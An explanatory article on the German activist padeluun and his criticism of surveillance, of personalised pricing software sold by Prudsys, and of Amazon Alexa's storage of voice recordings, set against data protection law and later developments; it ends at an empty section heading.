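# padeluun's criticism of automated decision-making and AI as surveillance

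## Who padeluun is and how he distinguishes seeing from observing

padeluun is a German artist and digital rights campaigner. He co-founded the association Digitalcourage in Bielefeld and has been its artistic lead since 2024, according to the short official biography BigBrotherAwards' *padeluun*. For about two decades he has criticised systems that collect data on people in order to judge, price or police them. He has done so in essays, in award speeches about a pricing program and about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and in a 2026 poem about state surveillance. Digitalcourage dates from 1987 and carried the name FoeBuD until 2012. It lives mainly on membership fees and donations, which according to Digitalcourage's *Transparenzbericht* made up about 1.1 million of its 1.3 million euros of income in 2023.

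He has also worked inside parliament, as one of 17 outside experts who sat with 17 members of parliament on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013. Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Demokratie und Staat* (2011), a membership list, places him under the FDP, the liberal junior partner in the governing coalition. In his review, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), he wrote that party discipline had been stronger than he expected and that he often held the deciding vote. He sometimes gave that vote to texts his allies found too weak, in return for deletions that nobody outside could see. One of the results he valued most was a recommendation to introduce anonymous digital cash.

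### The awards and their speeches

The campaign group Privacy International presented the first Big Brother Awards in Britain in 1998, and FoeBuD brought them to Germany in 2000, as Borchers recounts in *Data protection over the long haul*. The jury gives these negative prizes to companies, authorities and politicians it considers to have violated privacy. Anyone may propose a candidate. The form on BigBrotherAwards' *Nominate* requires only a name and reasons, and the jury can do further research itself. Jurors come from groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, a large hacker association, and the German Association for Data Protection. padeluun sat on the jury for many years, but he was not one of the four jurors at the 2026 ceremony, where BigBrotherAwards' *Credits und Danksagungen* (2026) lists him as the slam poet.

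For each winner, one juror gives a laudatio, a speech explaining the choice. It is a researched polemic rather than a study, and the winner is usually absent. EDRi's *Big Brother Awards Germany 2013* (2013) reports that winners had collected only three German awards by April 2013. In DW's *Big Brother Awards* (2012), padeluun said of the winning companies, "Sometimes they have a backbone, but it's seldom," and named Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom as two that had accepted their awards.

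The 2020 speech on the fashion chain H&M shows the kind of evidence involved. Team leaders had questioned staff about private matters in seemingly casual chats and filed the answers. In BigBrotherAwards' *Hennes & Mauritz (H&M)*, the juror reports that several employees had shown their files in person but could not be quoted because they still worked there and feared consequences. The audience therefore had to take the juror's word for part of the case. About two weeks later, the Hamburg data protection authority fined H&M 35.3 million euros, which the organisers announced in BigBrotherAwards' *35 Millionen Euro Bußgeld für H&M* (2020). The fine strongly corroborates the speech but is weak evidence of the award's influence, because the authority had been investigating since the previous year. The organisers nevertheless count the fine among their effects.

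Courts do not always agree with the jury. An administrative court in Hanover allowed Amazon to record its warehouse workers' performance continuously because this made "objective feedback" possible. The data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony had considered the practice a serious interference with the workers' rights. Borchers reports that the jury gave the Hanover judges an award in 2025. BigBrotherAwards' *Update zum BBA 2024* (2025) reports that a higher regional court in Frankfurt ruled the same year that Deutsche Bahn, which had received an award in 2024, may not require an e-mail address or mobile number to buy a ticket. A laudatio may therefore anticipate a court ruling or conflict with one, and its factual claims need checking separately from its verdict.

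### Terms from data protection law

Much of this criticism rests on a few legal ideas. The oldest is informational self-determination, the right to decide, in principle, who may use one's personal data and for what. The German Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the Basic Law in December 1983, in a judgment on a planned census. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop using their other freedoms, such as the freedom to demonstrate. The state may restrict the right only if it has a clear statute and an overriding public interest, and if the restriction is proportionate.

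The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes part of this idea a legal duty for those who handle personal data. Under Article 5, they may collect and keep only the data that a stated purpose requires, which is called data minimisation. The same article restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Critics use the term "function creep" when an authority or company later uses data or equipment for something other than what parliament or the public first approved.

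Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict a person's traits or behaviour. Scoring is profiling that produces a number others use to make a decision about the person, such as whether to grant a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, statutes with safeguards and explicit consent. The article does not apply if a human seriously reviews the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one gap by ruling, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be a fully automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it.

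These rules are under revision. The European Commission received a 2026 award for its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that civil rights groups accuse of weakening data protection, as Scheibchen (2026) reports in *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“*.

### The argument of "Indiskretion Ehrensache"

padeluun set out his basic objection to surveillance in a one-page essay, *Indiskretion Ehrensache* (2007), for the journal of FIfF, an association of German computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. The title reverses a stock phrase, "discretion is a point of honour". He begins with his own manners. He is sometimes a very indiscreet person, he admits, and all human communication crosses a boundary anyway. He nods at strangers, smiles, steps aside for them. What he does not do is stare at people in a way that degrades them to objects. Between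 him and those he addresses there is no power relation and no technical distance. He is someone who sees and whom others see in turn, "not an observer".

padeluun says most people don't mind being seen in public but do mind someone watching their every step. The difference depends more on whether they can look back than on how much information is involved. People can notice, speak to or avoid a passer-by who notices their face. A welfare office that looks up a claimant's bank accounts can cut their benefits, while the claimant has no comparable view of the office.

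The essay does not explore how power and technical distance can occur separately. On padeluun's terms, Meta's camera glasses allow observation through technical distance alone. The wearer stands face to face with the other person and holds no office, but the glasses can record inconspicuously, and the recording may reach people whom the person in it will never meet. Two German optician chains won a 2026 award for selling them, and Scheibchen quotes the juror Elisabeth Niekrenz's charge that they normalise total surveillance.

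From the street the essay moves to the state. padeluun lists fourteen items as signs that precautionary surveillance is growing:

- the anti-terror database, the bugging of homes, online searches of computers and the retention of all telephone connection data
- video surveillance, automatic number-plate recognition, toll systems and RFID chips (small radio tags)
- dragnet searches at banks, DNA analysis for petty offences, the administration of the unemployed and account queries by welfare offices
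- the transfer of air passenger data and the biometric measurement of all citizens, including a ban on smiling in passport photos

The list shows well how these measures accumulate, and padeluun used the method again in his 2026 poem, but it is a loose argument. Some of the measures were in force in 2007 and others were still plans. Connection data retention covers everyone who uses a telephone, whereas the police need a court order and a specific suspicion to bug a home. Calling both "precautionary" hides whether the state watches a suspect or the whole population, which matters most for his own distinction.

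He then asks who is responsible. He writes that the idea of a steering power with a plan behind it all is "probably only a conspiracy theory", and that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity can explain. He does see interests at work, saying that "fundamental capitalists" regard other people's rights as a threat to their business and that some members of the government treat the constitution as a nuisance. But he argues that it makes no difference to "us down here" whether those at the top are stupid or malicious, because the attacks on freedom are systematic either way. One of his examples is the biometric passport, which he says came by way of Brussels after the Bundestag had opposed it.

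padeluun uses the road toll as his example of function creep. Cameras over German motorways photograph passing vehicles to check whether lorries have paid. If parliament wants to permit the system only for tolls, padeluun writes, one simply waits two or three years for a suitable criminal case, uses it to stir up emotions and then opens the cameras to surveillance after all.

Half of this was accurate. Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble had called for police access to toll data in 2005, but the Bundestag did not grant it. The toll statute prohibited any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other laws, and the act that replaced it in 2011 kept the prohibition. The toll cameras therefore show that there was political pressure towards function creep and that a precisely worded ban can withstand it. The account queries on padeluun's list would have been a better example of function creep.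 The legislature created the query system in 2002 to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, then opened it to tax and welfare offices in 2005. In June 2007 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the scheme but found the rule for welfare offices too vague.

### The essay against the security case

The weakest passage concerns terrorism. In it, padeluun asks where the members of parliament are who will stand up and declare, "There is no terror threat, Germany is a safe country." He plainly wants this said but offers no evidence for it. He advises readers to ring a neighbour's doorbell and ask whether the neighbour feels threatened, which would measure fear but reveal little about the actual danger.

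Schäuble and the security agencies could point to real attacks and plots. Three of the pilots in the attacks of September 11, 2001 had lived in Hamburg. Bombers had struck commuters in Madrid in 2004 and in London in 2005. In July 2006 two men left suitcase bombs on regional trains from Cologne, and only faults in the bombs' construction kept them from exploding. In September 2007 police arrested the so-called Sauerland group, which had been collecting chemicals for car bombs. Advocates of new powers argued from such cases that the threat of punishment does not deter attackers who are prepared to die, so the state has to learn of a plot beforehand. They also argued that plotters communicate by telephone and computer, and that investigators cannot consult connection data that the telephone companies have already deleted. The reason they gave for a joint anti-terror database was that separate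 agencies may each hold only part of the information about a plot.

Given this, the flat denial is wrong. In 2007 padeluun could have defended a more modest claim, that the risk to any one resident was very small and that no Islamist attack had yet killed anyone in Germany. The second part stopped being true in 2011, when a gunman killed two American airmen at Frankfurt airport. In 2016 an attacker drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market and killed twelve people.

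The essay also doesn't examine whether the measures work. padeluun writes that readers should ask themselves whether they want "security or video surveillance", as if the second could not contribute to the first. The evidence at the time was mixed. Station cameras did not stop the men with the suitcases, but police published the footage and arrested the first suspect a day later. Targeted observation of known suspects led to the Sauerland arrests. Mass screening did worse. After September 2001 the German police searched the records of millions of people for "sleepers". In 2006 the Constitutional Court noted that the search had apparently not exposed any, and it restricted such dragnets to cases of concrete danger. padeluun could have cited this finding to support his objection to watching everybody, though not his objection to everything on the list.

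The distinction between seeing and observing does not depend on denying that the threat is real. If it is real, a camera or database still creates a one-sided view, and the people within it still cannot look back. But that one-sidedness must then be weighed against a possible gain in safety, measure by measure, and a surveillance power with a real gain and strict limits may be justified. The warning about function creep also still applies, arguably more strongly, since a parliament is most likely to loosen an earlier limit when a genuine attack occurs.

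padeluun is partly right not to care whether stupidity or malice is at work. A person whom a faulty database wrongly flags at a border suffers the same delay whatever its designers intended, and legal limits should not depend on the good character of those in office. But the difference matters considerably to anyone who wants to change a policy, because information can correct ignorance but will do little against bad intent. padeluun's own conduct suggests that he thought so too. He ends the essay by urging readers to join any political party and take on responsibility. Three years later he took his seat on the inquiry commission, and in his review for the Deutscher Bundestag he wrote that he had the impression the members of parliament had taken in much of what the experts explained.

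## Prudsys: software that sets prices from customer data

In May 2017, padeluun gave the laudatio for Prudsys AG in the consumer protection category. The company had grown out of Chemnitz University of Technology and sold retailers the Realtime Decisioning Engine (RDE). GK Software (2017), the retail software group that Prudsys joined that year, lists the RDE's uses as recommendations, marketing automation and dynamic pricing. In his speech, *Consumer Protection (2017)*, padeluun accused the chief executive, Jens Scholz, of being "an accessory to profiteering" and of promoting social discord.

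### The charge of price discrimination

padeluun's main claim was that the program lets a retailer charge the highest price a customer will just accept, whether for apples, milk or a digital camera. The price then depends on the buyer instead of the product's value. He called this price discrimination, since two people may pay different amounts for the same thing. Economists use the term neutrally, for student tickets as much as for hidden surcharges, but he meant it as an accusation.

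The retailer needs data for this, and padeluun pointed to loyalty cards as a source. A card shows what someone usually buys and when, how much they spend on average and whether they pay in cash. The retailer can use this to estimate household size and to send coupons that steer the customer towards more profitable goods. The chain's head office adds data on the weather, the season, the time of day and competitors' promotions, then changes the electronic price tag on the shelf.

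The speech conflates personalised and dynamic pricing here. Loyalty card data make personalised pricing possible, in which customers pay different prices for the same product at the same time because of what the shop knows about them. A shelf tag that responds to the weather is dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time but is the same for everyone at the shelf. *Personalisierte Preise* (2016), a paper by Zander-Hayat, Domurath and Groß for the German government's consumer advisory council, makes this distinction and notes that dynamic prices often result from competition between sellers.

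Most of padeluun's examples aren't personalised pricing. In one, a single father rushes from work to the daycare centre and shops wherever is on the way. He pays more because he has no time to compare prices, and the shop needs no information about him. In another, a chain's DVDs cost 30 per cent more in Rahden, a poorer town, than in better-off Lübbecke, so the price depends on the location, though padeluun does present this case as a milder forerunner. In a third, a woman cancelled a hotel booking 17 times to save 1.38 euros, presumably because the price kept changing. Only his warning that travel sites charge more to people who use a Mac or an iPhone concerns something about the buyer. His speech therefore mixes up different forms of changing prices. In *Dynamische Preisgestaltung in der digitalisierten Welt* (2020), the economists Spann and Skiera complain that public debate often does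 this, which makes the advantages and drawbacks of these forms hard to analyse.

Despite his anger, padeluun asked for little. He proposed no law and no limit on what retailers may store. He told Prudsys it could have used data mining to fight disease and hunger. He advised his listeners to book trips on a Windows computer, but then told them there was "virtually no escape".

### How a program finds the price

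dotSource's *Dynamic Pricing* (2019), a bachelor's thesis that draws on Prudsys's white papers, explains the method. The program uses past sales to estimate how strongly demand for a product falls as its price rises. In the simplest case, sales q fall linearly with the price p, so q = a − bp. If each unit costs the shop c, the shop's profit is (p − c)(a − bp), which is highest at p = (a/b + c)/2. For products with few sales, the program uses the estimate from similar products. It then sets a price, records the clicks and purchases that follow and corrects its estimate, all within limits the retailer chooses.

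No individual customer appears in that formula. The price becomes personalised when the program makes a separate estimate for each customer or small group, based on their past purchases and clicks. The shop can then charge each of them close to the most they are likely to pay.

In an invented example, a shop buys coffee machines for 30 euros each. Anna never compares prices and would pay up to 120 euros for one, while Ben waits for offers and would pay up to 80. If the shop has to charge both the same price, its best choice is 80 euros, which brings a profit of 100 euros from two sales, compared with 90 from selling only to Anna at 120. If it can predict the most each of them will pay, it charges Anna 120 and Ben 80 and makes 140. The extra 40 euros comes entirely from Anna, and Ben still pays 80.

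If the machine costs the shop 60 euros, the shop's best single price is 120 euros. It then earns 60 euros from Anna, and Ben doesn't buy one. With two prices, the shop earns 80 euros, Anna still pays 120, and Ben gets a machine. Whether personalised pricing helps the thriftier customer therefore depends on what the single price would have been.

The shop can do all of this with one price tag, by writing 120 euros on the shelf and sending Ben a coupon for 40.

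### What Prudsys sold

Most of the company's own descriptions concern prices per product. An early version of the software optimised prices for single products and product groups and kept customer scoring in a separate module. A later release changed the price of daily offers according to clicks and overall demand, while another module fitted the shop's design to each visitor. padeluun told his audience that their neighbours see a different "surface" when they shop online, which was true of the page layout but doesn't mean that the neighbours saw different prices. In the spring of the award, the company ran a student competition on forecasting sales for an online pharmacy with automatic prices. Its announcement, *Dynamic pricing challenges students around the world attending the DATA MINING CUP* (2017), describes prices that follow "changing market factors".

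Personal coupons, by contrast, are effectively personalised pricing, because two customers with different coupons pay different amounts for the same product on the same day based on data about them. padeluun quoted a passage in which Prudsys recommended automatically created personal coupons as a way of "implementing personalized pricing". Retailers could send them by newsletter or app, or print them at the till. In the German text in FIfF-Kommunikation, he explains that the printed coupons are why till receipts have lately become so long. In a press release about a joint product with the coupon company acardo, Prudsys also promised coupon values "optimized, depending on customer affinity". Zander-Hayat and colleagues leave ordinary mobile coupons out of their paper, but they conclude that a similar scheme at the supermarket chain Kaiser's Tengelmann, which calculated offers for each cardholder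 before each visit, amounted to personalised pricing.

It is less clear whether Prudsys also sold individual list prices. According to the thesis, the program takes in customers' purchases and sociodemographic data at the start, and one passage mentions the best "customer-individual" price. Chain Store Age's *Prudsys updates personalization tool* (2014) reports that the program generated "dynamic prices" from user behaviour. Both descriptions fit a program that uses each shopper's data to set an individual price, but they also fit one that pools everyone's clicks to find a common price. The charge of price discrimination therefore holds for the discounts, for which padeluun had the company's own words as evidence, but he did not show that the program set a different shelf or screen price for each person.

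He also applied the company's figures too broadly. In a passage about retailers who haggle with customers behind the screen, he said that Prudsys's algorithms made a billion decisions a day and accounted for eight billion dollars of trade a year. In the acardo release, the company gave the same numbers for product recommendations, and they don't measure how many people paid a personalised price.

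### Replies from the company, the industry and economists

EDRi's *BBA Germany 2017* (2017) explains that the organisers inform winners a few days in advance and invite them to respond or attend. padeluun telephoned Scholz shortly before the ceremony. The only account of the call is padeluun's own, in BigBrotherAwards' *Prudsys will Preisdiskriminierung „ausdiskutieren“* (2017). By his account, Scholz said that society had yet to debate the ethics of such software and that the subject would not go away soon. padeluun added that Prudsys then held its own event and did not invite the critics.

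The debate was already in full swing in 2016, according to Zander-Hayat and colleagues, who cited a survey in which 57 per cent of respondents preferred uniform prices to personalised ones. Scholz's company was also already selling the tools, and a public debate needs participants from outside the trade. At its customer conference in Berlin the month after the award, Prudsys held a panel on artificial intelligence in retail with one panellist each from the retail research institute IFH Köln, the trade publication etailment and Prudsys itself (Prudsys, 2017).

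Two years later, in *Gold German Stevie Award*, Prudsys described a program that forecasts when a supermarket will sell out of a fresh product and cuts the price if this is likely to happen after the best-before date. Scholz called it "a win-win situation" because shops destroy less food. This form of dynamic pricing gives every shopper the reduction and requires no customer profile, so padeluun's objection to the use of personal data does not apply.

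Others in the industry had answered similar criticism before the award. In *Kein Wert für alle*, Wadhawan (2016) asked Michael Feindt, founder of the pricing company Blue Yonder, whether it was fair for a single mother short of time to pay more on a Saturday afternoon than a childless couple with two incomes. Feindt replied that the differences came to a few cents, which often did not matter to customers but mattered greatly to retailers, and that his company used no data on individuals. Raimund Bau, whose start-up SO1 ran the scheme at Kaiser's Tengelmann, said that the scheme only lowered the shelf price and that anything else would be unfair. The invented coffee machine example shows the weakness in Bau's argument. Anna never pays more than the shelf price, but the shop can afford to set that price at 120 euros because it has a coupon for Ben.

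Economists have a more general defence. If everyone pays according to their willingness to pay, a seller can profitably serve people whom a single price would exclude, some of them poor. Ben is an example when the machine costs the shop 60 euros. Zander-Hayat and colleagues accept the theory but doubt that shops will behave this way. They expect retailers to give discounts to customers they find attractive and can easily identify, and possibly to push others out of the market. A shop also has little reason to offer a customer its lowest price if the customer believes a higher price is low.

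Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of wealth. padeluun's single father may have little money and still accept a high price because he has only ten minutes to shop. A program that learns this from his purchases will charge him more, while a rich customer with time to compare prices may get the discount. People who guard their privacy also lose out. If Ben refuses a loyalty card, the shop cannot send him a coupon, and he faces the shelf price of 120 euros. Personalised prices can still help some poor buyers, so these objections don't refute the economists. But a retailer who wants to help those buyers could openly offer discounts to pensioners or the unemployed, without estimating the most each customer would pay.

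### What customers cannot see

The best part of the speech is about unequal knowledge. Padeluun argued that customer and trader can bargain as equals at a market stall, but that in an online shop "only one party is bargaining", because the merchant knows everything about the customers and they know nothing about the merchant. He was applying his older complaint about observers to commerce.

"Everything" and "nothing" are exaggerations. Customers can compare sellers within seconds, and Wadhawan describes an arms race between pricing algorithms and bargain-hunting apps. But comparison works less well when prices differ between people as well as between shops. Zander-Hayat and colleagues point out that customers assume a displayed price is the same for everyone, so they have no reason to ask whether theirs is personalised. Customers also can't easily contest a price without knowing what others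 paid. German law in principle lets sellers set their prices freely. It forbids discrimination by characteristics such as sex or origin, but a customer would first have to discover that one of these had affected the price.

Publishing the code would hardly help. Bau told Wadhawan that his company could not disclose the factors in its model because people cannot read them the way they read older statistics. Zander-Hayat and colleagues agree that customers could not follow the calculation, but they still want shops to mark personalised prices, name the criteria behind them and show a standard price next to them. They also want customers to be able to refuse without being disadvantaged, and regulators to check the criteria for discrimination. These proposals are more useful than padeluun's advice to change computers. With a standard price in particular, Anna would see at once that she is paying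 40 euros more than necessary.

EU law has adopted a small part of this. Since May 2022, online sellers have had to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. They do not have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay. The duty covers distance and doorstep sales, but not purchases at a supermarket till, purely dynamic prices or package holidays.

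*Preisdifferenzierung im Onlinehandel*, a study by the German eWeb Research Center, found in test purchases from 2015 that prices for expensive package holidays varied with user characteristics and operating system. It found no such difference for cheap packages or in ten other sectors, including flights, fashion, insurance and food. A European Commission study of 160 shopping sites in 2018 also found no consistent evidence of personalised prices, though most of the sites changed the order in which they showed offers. padeluun's tip about Macs therefore had some basis, but his picture of a customer with "virtually no escape" did not match the evidence. However, such tests can miss personal coupons and prices that depend on years of purchases under one account, and both studies are now old.

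In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published its first findings on what critics there call "surveillance pricing", based on documents from companies that supply pricing tools. These suppliers had worked with at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history or mouse movements to set individual prices. The commission's staff illustrated this with hypothetical cases, so the findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often shops use them.

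American lawmakers have begun to regulate such pricing before better figures are available. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to label prices that an algorithm has set from personal data. In July 2026, New Jersey went further and banned the practice for groceries. Its law covers data that shops collect online and through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also halted new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS reports in *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). That measure fits padeluun's suspicion of electronic tags, although a shelf label that everyone can read is poorly suited to charging each person a different price.

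Seattle enacted a ban on surveillance pricing in October 2026, and New York's city council passed one by 44 votes to 5 in November, with fines of up to 1,000 dollars per violation. The New York bill exempts "legitimate and transparent" discounts and loyalty programmes, Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. If a coupon whose value an algorithm sets for an individual customer counts as legitimate and transparent, the ban will not cover the clearest case of personalised pricing among Prudsys's products. The Federal Trade Commission's draft policy of August 2026 favours disclosure over a ban, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026).

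### Credit scores and the right to contest a price

A stronger remedy than disclosure would be a right to contest the price. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people such a right against some fully automated decisions, and the Court of Justice interpreted it broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked which data the score was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and the general principles of the calculation but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

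The court disagreed and treated a score as the decision itself when a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender has never seen the calculation and the agency would have no duty to explain it. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the state's data protection authority, observed that banks in practice treat a mediocre score as an unquestionable fact and usually refuse the loan.

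Part of this reasoning carries over to prices. A program's estimate of what Anna will pay resembles a score, and a shop that adopts it automatically relies on it completely. The software supplier could not avoid Article 22 by arguing that the retailer sets the price. But Article 22 also requires a legal effect or a similarly significant one, and an extra 40 euros for a coffee machine will rarely qualify. Europe's data protection authorities have suggested that a personalised price could qualify if it is high enough to effectively bar someone from a good or service. An insurance premium might do so. The reasoning applies most easily to the price of credit, since companies also use scores to decide what contract terms to offer, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Schufa-Score*.

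For decisions that do qualify, the court also ruled in February 2025 that people must receive an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Complaints have continued about SCHUFA, which stores data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, a June 2026 report by the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), covers complaints about the transparency of SCHUFA's new score.

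padeluun has criticised credit scoring himself, in his 2022 laudatio for the Swedish payment company Klarna. Klarna buys customers' invoices from online shops and collects the money later. In *Consumer Protection (2022)*, padeluun said that the company applies "the usual scoring algorithms" to divide buyers into "good" and "bad" customers, and he called this sorting inhumane. A fellow juror had given the speech for a 2019 award to Precire, whose software analysed the speech of job applicants to assess their personality.

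The word "inhumane" obscures a difference between Klarna and Prudsys. Klarna loses money if a buyer does not pay, so it has a legitimate reason to estimate that risk, even if it collects far more data than the estimate requires. A shop that wants to know the most Anna would pay does not face this risk, because she pays at once. Data minimisation is therefore a stronger objection to the shop's data collection, since the shop could sell her the machine without knowing anything about her.

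In the Klarna speech, padeluun proposed a remedy, which he had not done in 2017. He called for electronic cash that would let people pay online anonymously, an idea he had already supported on the Bundestag's inquiry commission. If someone paid this way and used no customer account, a shop would have much less history from which to calculate a price, though it could still recognise their phone or browser. Electronic cash would not help people who buy on credit, because a lender has to know something about the borrower.

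## Amazon Alexa: a voice assistant that stores what it hears

In April 2018, a year after the Prudsys speech, padeluun gave the consumer protection award to Amazon for its voice assistant Alexa. Amazon's Echo had been the first smart speaker on the German market, and Google had followed in August 2017, according to a background paper by vzbv (2020). Amazon processed voice commands on its own servers, and the jury objected mainly to its keeping the recordings there, where someone could play them back months later. The recordings made it possible to monitor everyone in the home, and the jury found it unclear who else had access to them.

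### How padeluun makes his case

padeluun (2018), in *Amazon Alexa*, opens with a staged dialogue. He asks the device who has won, and an Alexa voice answers that the award goes to Amazon. He then asks whether he really has to give reasons, decides that he doesn't, congratulates Amazon and hands over to the presenter. After a pause he tells the audience to stay seated. The joke treats the case as obvious, which it plainly wasn't to the people who had bought such a speaker, and he spends the rest of the speech arguing it.

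He had tried the device for a few days and liked being able to set an eight-minute timer while cooking pasta, or snarl for ten more minutes of sleep without turning over. But Amazon then has a recording and knows when he gets up. Setting an alarm used to happen only on his phone, he says, and now it becomes part of the "Big Data owned by Amazon". This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on Amazon doing anything sinister. To run a timer, Amazon needs the number of minutes but not a recording of the person who asked for it, and certainly not months later.

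His second good point is that whoever installs the device can open an app, see a dated list of everything it has recorded and replay each item. He recommends that counsellors of stalking victims keep this in mind. In the terms of padeluun's 2007 essay, the account holder becomes an observer of partner, children and guests, who may not know that the list exists. He also describes a new habit of calling out "Alexa, please order one hundred cans of ravioli" when he enters someone's home. If the owners look nervous, he knows that the home is bugged. The prank works because the speaker responds to any voice in the room, so it also records visitors who never agreed to this.

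padeluun does not accuse Amazon of secretly recording everything. A technician from the organisation Tactical Tech had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that nobody could rule this out, since the device encrypts what it sends. padeluun guesses that Amazon will "probably stay on the safe side" and says that the intended use is bad enough. Later tests bear him out. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London found no evidence that smart speakers record constantly, though the speakers did activate by mistake when television dialogue was playing.

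His argument about patents is weaker. He lists patents for recognising speakers and their moods, and for searching all speech for keywords in order to play advertisements, so that a couple discussing dinner would hear an offer from a nearby restaurant. Companies patent many things they never build. padeluun expects this reply and says he has heard it for thirty years, while everything that "would never be implemented" has become normal. That is too sweeping, since the speaker that interrupts a couple with a restaurant offer has not arrived. Amazon did begin selling a wristband in 2020 that judged the wearer's tone of voice, but it dropped the product in 2023. In 2025 it bought Bee, whose wristband transcribes conversations without a wake word.

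The comparison with state bugging is also strained. padeluun recalls that Justice Minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger resigned in 1996 because her own party backed the bugging of private homes, and says that people now invite the eavesdroppers in. But police bug homes covertly and can use what they hear to imprison someone, whereas an Echo's owner chose to buy it and can unplug it. The comparison works better for the owner's guests and children, who did not make that choice.

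### The path of a spoken command

The microphone is always on, but at first the speaker only checks for the wake word, "Alexa". The device stores the last few seconds of sound, continually overwriting them, and a small program compares them with a stored pattern. If the match is close enough, the speaker lights up and sends Amazon what follows, along with a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Requiring a closer match reduces recordings of people who never addressed the speaker, but makes it miss its owner's requests more often. In 2020, researchers in Bochum found more than 1,000 word sequences that wrongly activate voice assistants, including "unacceptable", which activated Alexa.

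A program on Amazon's servers then turns the sound into text, for example "timer, 8 minutes". A second program identifies what the user wants (a timer) and the details (eight minutes), and a third carries out the request and sends back a spoken reply. In 2018, Amazon kept the recording and the transcript in the customer's account. Staff transcribed a sample of recordings by hand and compared their transcripts with the first program's, and Amazon trained that program on the corrections. Strüver (2023) therefore describes Alexa in *Wieso eigentlich Alexa?* as both a convenience for its users and an infrastructure with which Amazon collects data and develops and tests AI. padeluun likens Alexa, as it learns, to a puppy that buries what it picks up "like old rotten bones" in Amazon's data garden.

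Data minimisation is possible at several points on this path. The smart speaker could convert speech to text on the device and send only the text, or send nothing if the request is to set a timer. This requires a faster chip and more memory, and it works better for a limited set of commands than for open questions. A song request or an order still has to reach a server in some form.

Amazon could also delete each recording as soon as Alexa has answered. Timers would work just as well. Amazon would lose material for correcting errors, which matters most for dialects, children's speech and unusual names, and would have more trouble telling household members apart by voice. Customers could no longer check what the speaker had recorded by mistake.

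A third possibility is for Amazon to keep recordings for training only if people consent. Fewer people would take part, and those who did might not speak like everyone else, so Amazon would probably have to pay additional speakers. The account holder also cannot consent on behalf of a visitor, as padeluun's ravioli prank shows.

He asks for "privacy by design", building such limits into a product from the start. He tells his listeners to set the alarm by hand for a few more years, until products are built this way.

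### Amazon's answer

Basic Thinking (2018) reports that the winners that year, including Amazon, fought back harder than usual. The organisers responded with an update, listed by BigBrotherAwards (2018), and used its title to call Amazon's statement wrong on several counts.

Amazon's general defence has changed little over the years. It says the speaker sends nothing until it detects the wake word, a light shows when it is sending, and a button switches off the microphones. Customers can listen to their recordings and delete them individually or all at once. Amazon says it keeps recordings because they improve recognition, which benefits every customer.

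Most of this is true, and it corrects one of padeluun's points. According to press reports collected by the human rights league ILMR (2018), he said that nobody knew how long Amazon stored the files. Amazon stored them until the customer deleted them. This default is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, because most people never open the list of files. The deletion controls also don't address his point about the household, because account holders can use the list to check on everyone else at home as well as on Amazon, and only they can delete anything.

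### What became known later

padeluun's question about who else had access soon received several answers. In December 2018 the computer magazine *c't* reported that a man who had asked Amazon for his own data had received about 1,700 recordings of a stranger. Amazon blamed human error.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors around the world listened to Alexa recordings and transcribed them. Some reviewed up to 1,000 clips per shift. They saw the customer's first name, account number and device serial number. Amazon replied that staff reviewed only an extremely small sample. Its help pages had said that it used requests to train its systems, but not that people listened to them. That summer it let customers opt out of human review. Such review is an ordinary part of building speech recognition and was not a scandal in itself, but customers could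 not have consented to something they had not been told about. The jury had therefore been right to call access to the recordings unclear.

BigBrotherAwards' *Alexa-Aufnahmen als Beweismittel zugelassen* (2020) reports that in 2020 a court in Regensburg became the first in Germany to admit Alexa recordings as evidence, and that Amazon had voluntarily handed over the two files from the night of the crime. Such evidence may help to solve a serious crime, but it exists only because Amazon stored recordings that it no longer needed to answer a command.

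In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and of retaining transcripts even after parents had asked for deletion. American law allows companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. The authorities said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled the case, paying 25 million dollars and accepting limits on using such data for training, so no court tested the allegations. If the allegations are accurate, the deletion controls Amazon relied on in its defence did not work as it had promised parents.

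Amazon had meanwhile shown that Alexa could collect less data. On three Echo models, American customers who used English could have the device turn speech into text itself, so that no recording left the home. Amazon removed this option in March 2025, saying that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of the cloud and that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers had used the setting. It switched those customers to a setting under which it deletes recordings after processing them.

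The technical reason is plausible for conversations with a large language model, but not for setting a timer, which those devices could already do. The low figure is also weak evidence of what people want, because few customers change a default setting on a speaker. The change fits padeluun's warning that the company controls such a device and can revise the terms after the sale.

### From voice commands to chatbots

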